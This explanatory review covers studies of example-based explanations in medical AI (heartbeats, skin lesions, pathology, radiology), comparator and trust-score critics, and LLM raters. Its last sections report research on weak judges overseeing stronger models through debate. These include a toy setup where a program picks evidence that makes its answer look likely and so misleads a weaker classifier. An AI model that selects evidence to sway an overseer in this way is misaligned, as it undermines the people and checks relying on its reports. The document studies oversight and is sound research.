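In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked 11 physicians and 3 medical students to judge a neural network's classifications of heartbeats. Each heartbeat was a short stretch of an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The heartbeats were either normal or one of three irregular kinds: supraventricular (starting above the heart's lower chambers), ventricular (starting in them) or fusion (a mixture of ventricular and normal).

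Everyone used three displays:

- Feature importance: the predicted class, its probability, and highlights on the parts of the trace that LIME rated as most important.
- Neighbours: the 50 nearest neighbours in the training data, measured in the network's last hidden layer. A bar chart counted their labels, a row of coloured dots ranked them by similarity, and a plot laid their traces on top of each other.
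- Neighbours and editor: the same, with tools to stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the heartbeat and see how its neighbours changed.

In the display with neighbours, the prediction was the majority label of the 50 neighbours, so the explanation was sound in the same way as the votes in *Wrapper Boxes*. Participants judged 12 heartbeats with each display, and the prediction was wrong for four of the 12. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction.

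| | Feature importance | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With feature importance, participants agreed with wrong predictions 73% of the time, more often than with right ones. With neighbours, they agreed with wrong predictions 48% of the time and with right ones slightly more often than before, which is the pattern a good explanation should produce. Suresh and colleagues give no significance test, but a rough calculation from the averages and the spread between participants gives p ≈ 0.02 for the drop in agreement with wrong predictions.

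That calculation ignores differences between the heartbeats. Each display seems to have had its own set of heartbeats, and a gap of 25 points is only one heartbeat in four, so one unusually convincing wrong prediction could account for much of the gap. Participants who didn't agree with a prediction often wanted more information about the patient rather than rejecting it, which could still prevent a mistake in a hospital.

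These agreement rates are the only measured results; the rest come from recordings of participants thinking aloud. When shown feature importance, seven participants leaned towards the right class, then saw the model's wrong answer and found reasons to accept it. When shown neighbours, ten described the model's behaviour in clinical terms, such as the slope of a particular wave. These comments help explain the agreement rates, but they don't show how often such reasoning led to a better decision.

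The editor didn't improve the measured results, although participants always used it last, when they had the most practice. One participant guessed that stretching a narrow heartbeat would make its neighbours more normal. When it did, the participant became more confident in the model's answer. The test showed that the model responds to width, but such a model can still be wrong about the heartbeat.

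### What disagreement among neighbours can mean

When neighbours can come from any class, differing labels among them suggest that the prediction may be wrong. A program can use this to flag doubtful predictions, but a physician can also look at the traces and ask why the labels differ.

Suresh and colleagues describe several possible reasons. The case may be truly ambiguous, as with fusion beats, which resemble both normal and ventricular ones. The labels may depend on missing information. The people who labelled these heartbeats also saw the ones before and after, so some almost identical traces have different labels. Or the model may have learned too little about a rare class to find good matches.

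All the participants said they relied less on the model when the neighbours' traces varied a lot. Some could distinguish variation they would expect from variation that made the model look unreliable. But when the neighbours were a poor match, participants didn't realise that the training data might contain too few heartbeats like the one being classified. They understood this easily once the researchers explained it.

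The rarity of a class also affects the vote. In the training data, 89.3% of heartbeats were normal and 2.7% were supraventricular. If a certain shape occurred in 1% of normal heartbeats and 10% of supraventricular ones, about 89 normal and 27 supraventricular heartbeats in every 10,000 would have it. Most neighbours of a heartbeat with that shape would then be normal, even though the shape is ten times as common among supraventricular heartbeats.

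In ordinary use, a heartbeat with that shape would usually be normal. But Suresh and colleagues showed equal numbers of each class, so in their experiment the same shape would be strong evidence of a "supraventricular" heartbeat. They also included no normal heartbeats that the model had misclassified. Doubting a majority of normal neighbours therefore helped participants more than it would in a hospital, where the model would be right about 98% of the time.

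### Skin lesions and two ways to search

A much larger experiment found no benefit from similar images. For *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for each photograph of a skin lesion, first alone and then with one kind of support. The AI, a ResNet-34, was right 80.3% of the time on the test photographs.

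| Support | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each diagnosis | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images found by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often other people had chosen each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

Participants spent more than three times as long with similar images as with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that this kind of support takes too much effort, because people have to work out a diagnosis from how the images resemble the case.

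The way the AI chose the images probably matters at least as much. It always showed the four closest images from each of the seven diagnoses, so the labels gave no hint of which diagnosis the AI rated likely. People who saw the images had to compare 28 of them with the lesion, without the AI's prediction that the probabilities gave. The experiment compared examples with a prediction, so it doesn't show whether examples help someone check a prediction.

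Tschandl and colleagues then made the AI wrong on purpose by giving the highest probability to a random incorrect diagnosis. Among 155 people, genuine probabilities had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, while the false ones lowered it by a median of 6.3 points. Even the most experienced participants did worse. The researchers ran this test only with probabilities, so we don't know whether similar images would have protected people or misled them too.

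*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different result with lesions from the same large collection. One dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 lesions, then diagnosed them again after a day's break, this time seeing each lesion's six nearest neighbours and their labels. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

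These six images could come from any class, so their labels amounted to a prediction. A majority vote of the labels was right 89.2% of the time, more often than the participants who saw the same images. Much of the gain could have come from counting labels.

There was also no group that diagnosed the lesions twice without seeing neighbours. Almost 80% of the lesions were ordinary moles, so answering "mole" every time would have scored nearly 80%. The neighbours may have helped partly by reminding participants how common moles were in the test. But they did more than that, because a general shift towards answering "mole" would have made participants miss more melanomas. Participants instead missed fewer (14 of 64 instead of 21), and they also wrongly diagnosed melanoma less often (81 times instead of 171).

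Only the dermatologist and one resident did better than the majority vote, by three and four lesions out of 100 respectively. They had also been the most accurate without help. This fits the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that people who are good at a task combine better with an AI, but the differences are small.

### Letting pathologists steer the search

A similar image helps little if it doesn't share the features that matter to the physician. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, found that pathologists wanted to choose which features a search should match, such as one small gland in a picture full of other tissue. They also wanted to see the closest matches from different diagnoses, in effect rival-class neighbours, and one wanted to check "what else could this look like?"

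The researchers built a search tool that pathologists could steer in three ways. They could select part of the image, pick some of the results as better examples, or move a slider to ask for more or less of a feature. To make a slider for fused glands, for instance, a simple classifier learns the direction in feature space, v, that separates images with fused glands from images without them. If the patient's image is at position q, moving the slider halfway changes the search position to

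q + 0.5 × v.

The tool then shows the nearest neighbours of the new position.

Twelve pathologists each used this tool on three difficult prostate images and an ordinary similar-image search on three others. They rated the examples from the steerable tool as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7, p = 0.025) and trusted that tool more. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly (p = 0.55), but with 36 diagnoses for each tool, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of at least roughly 30 percentage points. Cai and colleagues say that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. Both tools showed similar images, so the study didn't test whether seeing such images is better than seeing none.

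Steering the search also changes what the labels on the results mean. The extent of gland fusion helps separate grade 3 prostate cancer from the more serious grade 4. If a pathologist asks for more fused glands, the search will probably return more grade 4 images, whatever the patient has. Those labels are useful for learning how the two grades differ, but it would be a mistake to count them as evidence that the patient has grade 4.

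### Recent studies in radiology

The best recent test of whether similar cases help physicians is *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025). Diseases of the eye socket are rare, and 28 of the 36 radiologists had little or no experience reading scans of them. Each radiologist diagnosed eight cases, four with a tool that ranked diseases by how similar their stored scans were to the patient's. They could use Google and medical reference sites for all eight, which makes this a harder comparison than one with unaided diagnosis. A specialist marked the answers without knowing whether the tool had been available.

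The radiologists were right in 91 of 144 readings without the tool (63.2%) and 106 of 144 with it (73.6%, p = 0.049). Average reading time hardly changed.

Rumberger and colleagues emphasise a larger difference. Accuracy was 55.9% when readers used only the usual reference sources and 70.6% when they used only the tool. But this comparison favours the tool, so the ten-point difference in overall accuracy is the fairer estimate. Without the tool, readers looked nothing up in 43 readings because they recognised the disease at once, and they got about 80% of these right. The 55.9% excludes these easier readings. When the tool was available, readers looked nothing up in only 11 readings, so the 70.6% includes many of the easier ones.

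The tool sometimes made readers less accurate. In three of the 48 cases, two out of three readers were right without it and none of three were right with it. The tool gave no single prediction for readers to accept or reject, so the result shows that similar cases can help with a difficult diagnosis but gives little evidence about whether they help readers catch a model's errors.

*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025) ran a smaller test with radiologists in training. They diagnosed lung diseases with 35.7% accuracy without similar cases and 53.6% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.302).

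Clinical results for explanations in general are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews 13 studies of whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) did look separately at right and wrong predictions. In this small study with prototypes, six radiologists judged how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. The model was wrong about half of them. It based its predictions on features that radiologists use, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its edge is. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the prediction. For another third they also saw a score for each feature, and for the rest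 they saw a typical image for each feature as well.

When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate if they saw both scores and images. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with both than with the prediction alone, and tended to be more confident in the wrong prediction. Scores without images made little difference to their accuracy on these errors. The result is tentative because only six of the model's errors appeared with each display, and the radiologists saw flat images instead of the full scans they were used to.

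The nodule study is still a useful contrast with the heartbeat study because its prototypes illustrated the model's description of the nodule and so couldn't contradict it. The 50 neighbours of a heartbeat could include many with a different label. This may be why physicians resisted wrong predictions better with neighbours, although the two studies also differed in task, model and comparison.

### What expertise changes

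None of these studies compared physicians with lay people on the same cases, but some compared more experienced physicians with less experienced ones. The table includes an earlier study of lung diseases by Pogarell and colleagues, which the 2025 lung study cites. The last column shows the drop in the error rate as a share of the original rate.

| Task and readers | Accuracy without similar cases | Accuracy with them | Errors removed |
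|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, eight residents | 59% | 84% | 61% |
| Skin lesions, one dermatologist | 85% | 92% | 47% |
| Lung diseases, students | 30% | 85% | 79% |
| Lung diseases, residents | 61% | 93% | 83% |

The less experienced readers gained more percentage points, but they also had more errors to correct. As a share of their errors, the gains were fairly similar. The comparison includes only one dermatologist, so we can't tell from it whether experts benefit less.

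An expert can judge which neighbours are relevant. In the heartbeat study, one participant saw a heartbeat whose neighbours were mostly normal. The normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, but the new heartbeat didn't. The participant disregarded the normal neighbours and correctly answered "supraventricular".

| | Normal | Supraventricular |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 neighbours | 30 | 20 |
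| Neighbours without a P-wave, like the new heartbeat | 3 | 16 |

Someone who only counts labels would answer "normal". A physician who knows that the P-wave matters would compare 16 with 3 and reject that answer. But 50 heartbeats differ in many ways, and a physician who already favours one answer can probably find a difference that supports it. The comparison is much more trustworthy if the physician decides which feature matters before looking at the labels.

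How much a physician can learn from a labelled example depends on their experience with the particular disease, which isn't the same as seniority. In the eye-socket study, senior radiologists were right 41% of the time with only the usual reference sources and 77% with only the similar-case tool (p = 0.01), a larger gain than residents had. These figures have the same bias as the overall ones, and each comes from about 30 readings. But a senior radiologist who has rarely seen a tumour of the tear gland may have as much to learn from a labelled example as a resident, and may be better at seeing whether it matches.

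## Machine critics that compare a prediction with similar examples

The volunteers who checked the robot Sam's bird labels missed more than half of its errors, whichever photographs they saw. A program can also check labels, by comparing the new case with similar stored cases and calculating how well the predicted label fits. With birds, such a program catches enough errors to make the classifier more accurate. Language models could use similar cases to argue for or against a prediction, but hardly anyone has tested whether the cases would make the models better critics.

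### A second network that compares photographs

Nguyen and colleagues call the network that re-ranked Sam's answers a comparator. It takes two photographs and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to show the same species. It starts from a copy of the classifier's image-processing layers and adds new layers that relate parts of one photograph to parts of the other.

The comparator learns from about 114,000 pairs of training photographs. For each photograph, the program builds the pairs as follows:

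1. It finds the most similar photographs of the same species, up to ten, and labels these pairs "same".
2. It lists the ten species that the classifier ranks as most likely and removes the true one.
3. It takes the most similar photograph from each remaining species and labels these pairs "different".

The "different" pairs are deliberately hard. If the program chose the other species at random, it would often pair a warbler with a gull, and the comparator could tell them apart without learning the small differences between two warbler species. When Nguyen and colleagues tried random species, the final accuracy was 86.55%, about two points lower than with hard pairs.

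To check a new photograph, the program retrieves one nearest neighbour from each of the ten likeliest species, and the comparator scores each of them against the photograph. The program then calculates

new score = classifier's confidence × comparator's score.

In one of the paper's examples, the photograph shows a Lazuli Bunting, but the classifier prefers Indigo Bunting.

| Species | Classifier's confidence | Comparator's score | Product |
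|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo Bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Blue Grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 8.6% |
| Lazuli Bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 15.7% |
| Florida Jay | 1% | 0.00 | 0.0% |

Lazuli Bunting now has the highest score, so the program corrects the label. Multiplying the scores lets the classifier's score still influence the ranking, which matters when the comparator is the weaker of the two. With one dog classifier, ranking the breeds by the comparator's score alone lowered accuracy from 78.75% to 75.34%, while ranking them by the product raised it to 79.58%.

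On bird photographs, the comparator raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. A perfect comparator would have removed about nine-tenths of the errors, because the right species was among the classifier's ten likeliest for 98.64% of the photographs. The best car and dog classifiers gained less, 1.33 and 0.49 points. The full system takes about seven times as long as the classifier alone. Skipping species to which the classifier gives a probability below 1% cuts the time by more than half and lowers accuracy by only 0.08 points.

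The comparator can also do the volunteers' task of accepting or rejecting labels. Nguyen and colleagues report that it was 90% to 92% accurate when it judged a classifier's labels. Accepting every label from the bird classifier would be about 86% accurate. At Sam's real error rate, people would have done worse than if they had accepted every label, but their task was harder because the comparator had already had a chance to correct the labels they judged.

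The comparator also confuses similar-looking species, which accounted for most of its wrong matches. Its confidence was fairly high even when it accepted a wrong label, averaging 92%, compared with 99% for right labels.

Nguyen and colleagues tried replacing the comparator with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two photographs' lists of numbers in the classifier's feature space. Ranking the likely species by cosine similarity alone was 60.20% accurate, against 87.72% for ranking by the comparator's score alone. But a vote among the 20 nearest photographs, using the same features and cosine similarity, was 85.46% accurate, and a small network trained to compare photographs from the same unchanged features reached 83.76%. The features therefore do contain the information needed to separate similar species, but comparing one photograph per species by angle is a poor way to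 extract it. Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the features don't separate similar species well enough.

### Knowledge of birds or knowledge of the model

Nguyen and colleagues then used the same comparator with five classifiers that had played no part in its training.

| Classifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the comparator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.22% | 83.60% | +23.38 points |
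| ResNet-34 | 62.81% | 83.83% | +21.02 points |
| ResNet-50 (a weaker version) | 62.98% | 83.62% | +20.64 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.40% | 88.45% | +6.05 points |
| NTS-Net | 87.04% | 87.14% | +0.10 points |

A comparator that had learned patterns specific to one classifier shouldn't transfer this well. The three ResNets also did 9 to 13 points better with this comparator than with comparators trained specifically for them. The likely reason is that it was built from a network already trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, and so benefited from earlier training on birds. The specially trained comparators were built from networks first trained on ImageNet's everyday objects. The classifier contributed its confidence scores and the list of likely species.

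This fits what happened with people. Yang and colleagues thought their participants had learned more about terrier breeds than about the classifier, and someone who compares a bird with photographs of other species it could be is also learning about birds.

The large gains for the weak classifiers have limited practical value. The comparator's parent network was right 85.83% of the time by itself, more often than any of the three ResNets was with the comparator, so anyone who had the parent network could have used it instead.

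The experiment also lacks a critic that uses no neighbours. Two networks together are often more accurate than either alone, even if neither uses stored examples. Measuring how much the neighbours add would require a second network of the same size and training that was given only the new photograph and the proposed label.

### Warning scores without a second network

Distances to neighbours can give a warning without any further training. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define a trust score:

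trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

A score below 1 means that the case is closer to some other class than to the predicted one, so the prediction may be wrong. In the invented warbler example from the beginning of this account, the new photograph was 2.83 from a Pine Warbler and 3.16 from the nearest Myrtle Warbler. If the model answers "Myrtle Warbler", the trust score is 2.83 / 3.16 = 0.89, which is a warning. But if the second number counts three times as much, the distances become 6.32 and 5.00, and the score rises to 1.26, which is no longer a warning.

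Before measuring, the method discards the most isolated members of each class, those whose tenth-nearest neighbour is farthest away. Otherwise a single Myrtle Warbler that looks like another species could make a wrong label seem well supported. Ford and Keane's typical digits probably helped people for a similar reason.

Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence when the data had a small or moderate number of features. It was less reliable with high-dimensional data, where the result depended on which network layer was used to compute the distances. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a low score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier for those data. The score therefore can't detect mistakes that even the best classifier would make. For example, if two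 defendants have identical records and only one reoffends, the distances between records can't show which prediction is wrong.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, count labels instead. Their method finds the nearest training examples separately in every layer of the network, then adds up the disagreements:

nonconformity = total number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from the prediction.

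To interpret the total, the method compares it with totals for held-out cases whose true labels are known:

credibility = share of held-out cases with a nonconformity at least as high.

Suppose a network has three layers and the method takes five neighbours in each. Four neighbours disagree with the prediction in the first layer, two in the second and none in the last, so the nonconformity is 6. If only 8 of 100 held-out cases score 6 or more, the credibility is 8%, which is low. Someone who saw only the five neighbours from the last layer, as people in most of the experiments did, would see them all agree with the prediction.

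The method works well on unusual inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave a network rotated images, or images from classes it had never seen, credibility was below 10%, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. The method also gave low credibility to images altered slightly to fool the network. But the experiments with people involved mostly ordinary errors. If a classifier mistakes an Eskimo dog for a malamute, for example, the image's neighbours in every layer may be malamutes, and then credibility would be high.

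In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied the same method to text. Using the neighbours to make the prediction changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on six tasks. To find important words, they removed one word at a time and measured how far the share of neighbours agreeing with the prediction fell. They didn't test whether a low share predicted errors.

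Later methods have added training to these ideas. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) measures how similar a case is to its nearest neighbours in every class and combines these similarities with the classifier's output to judge whether to trust the prediction. The comparator learns the measure of similarity itself. When 20 neighbours voted on the class, choosing them by the comparator's score gave 86.88% accuracy on birds, against 85.46% with cosine similarity. The 2018 results come from much smaller networks than today's, so they are weak evidence of how well either original score would work on a current model.

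### Language models that rate explanations

A language model can judge whether a prediction is right or rate how good an explanation is. Most of the research is about ratings, which have the same weakness as asking people what convinces them.

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model for both a rating and an answer. The judges had to say which of two species an iris belonged to, given four measurements of the flower and the average measurements of each species. The researchers ran each model 38 times to match the number of people. Each judge saw six flowers with similar flowers from the training data, with a LIME explanation, and with no explanation.

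All three kinds of judge gave lower ratings when there was no explanation. People's accuracy differed significantly between similar flowers and no explanation (p = 0.04), but not between similar flowers and LIME. Mistral's accuracy differed between all three conditions.

GPT-4o's accuracy didn't depend on the explanation. The researchers report an F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, of 1.00. That is exactly the value one gets if 113 of the 114 accuracy scores are identical and one differs. GPT-4o probably gave the same answers every time, with or without an explanation, perhaps because the average measurements were enough without one.

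The study also can't show whether similar flowers help a judge catch errors. Wang and colleagues chose six flowers for which the explanations pointed to the right species, so a judge who copied the label would have been right every time.

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) collected only ratings, without asking for an answer. GPT-5.4 took the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user and rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness. The five kinds of explanation included SHAP and LIME but not nearest neighbours.

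To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the study had 48 people rate some of the same explanations. The people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with GPT-5.4's across 32 pairs, which came from rating four explanations for eight qualities. If both people and GPT-5.4 tend to give higher marks for clarity than for usefulness in deciding what to do, that alone will produce a correlation, even if they disagree about which explanation is better. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from −0.89 to 1.00, but four explanations are too few to support firm conclusions.

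The faithfulness ratings come closest to measuring soundness, but they are hard to trust. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared them with a direct test, which removes the features that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. The ratings and the test results were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.13). The kind of explanation accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings, and the prompt named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 may have based its ratings on what it learned about SHAP and LIME in training rather than on the explanations it was given.

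### The missing test

A direct test would ask a language model whether another model's prediction is right, with and without retrieved examples. Published tests of this kind are very hard to find. The closest is probably Kenny and colleagues' study, which used 14 language models in place of people in the income task. But none of those models were shown the prediction alone, and standing in for people is a different task from finding as many errors as possible.

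Three kinds of example seem worth trying:

- Similar cases with their true labels. These could help a critic that knows little about the subject, as they seem to have helped radiologists with rare diseases of the eye socket.
- Similar cases that the model got wrong. This may be the most promising kind, given how well such cases warned people in the income and biography tasks.
- Training examples with a large influence on the prediction. These might show that the model had learned from a mislabelled case, which similarity alone could miss.

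In each case the critic should also judge the same predictions without examples and with random ones. The predictions need to include enough errors, and the critic has to make mistakes on the subject by itself, so GPT-4o and the irises would be a poor choice.

### When a critic helps a judge

Research on debate between language models suggests when such a critic would be useful, although it doesn't involve retrieved examples. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles and argued for its answers. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with each answer and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the argument for the answer.

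They scored the judge by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, F1 combines precision (the share of those verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of such answers that the judge identifies):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". A judge who accepts every prediction from a model that is right 60% of the time has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5%, because the F1 for "wrong" is zero.

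| Task | Strong model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
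| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers hardly any more often. Rival-class neighbours, by contrast, led the people judging Sam to reject many more correct labels.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Being better at solving the problems wasn't enough. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 points more of the programming problems than its judge but didn't help as a critic, while Qwen3.5-122B led by less than 9 points and helped a great deal. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. Because both conditions failed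 together, the experiment can't show whether one of them would be enough, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

The bird classifiers show a similar pattern. The comparator greatly improved classifiers that were right about 60% of the time, but it made almost no improvement to NTS-Net, which was about as good as the comparator itself. Designers should therefore measure how well the critic and the judge each do alone before giving the critic's opinion to the judge. If the critic uses retrieved examples, they should also test it without them, because a strong critic may be just as accurate either way.

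A long exchange doesn't seem necessary. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the answer and one critique, the judges did about as well.

### Chosen examples and random ones

The judge also needs to know how the evidence was chosen. In a toy form of debate, a weak image classifier sees only four of a picture's 36 squares, and a stronger program picks the squares that make its answer look most likely. In experiments from 2026 with a classifier trained on random squares, the program's answers became less accurate as it got better at picking. Adding an opponent that picked half of the squares mostly prevented this, but averaging the classifier's verdicts over random squares worked almost as well. Once the classifier had been trained on squares the programs picked, the opponent made little difference.

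A nearest-neighbour search also selects evidence, because it takes the photograph from each class that best supports that class. Five neighbours from the predicted class give evidence only for the prediction, while a neighbour from each likely species gives evidence for the alternatives too. The right control for the comparator would be a random photograph from each likely species.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report that test, but two of their other results suggest that closeness matters less than one might expect. Using the second-nearest photograph of each species instead of the nearest, in both training and testing, lowered accuracy from 88.59% to 88.06%, and using the third-nearest lowered it to 88.21%. In another test, they randomly deleted two-thirds of the stored photographs, which left about ten of each bird species and made the nearest one less similar on average. Accuracy on birds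 fell from 88.43% to 88.19%, and accuracy on dogs rose from 86.27% to 86.42%.
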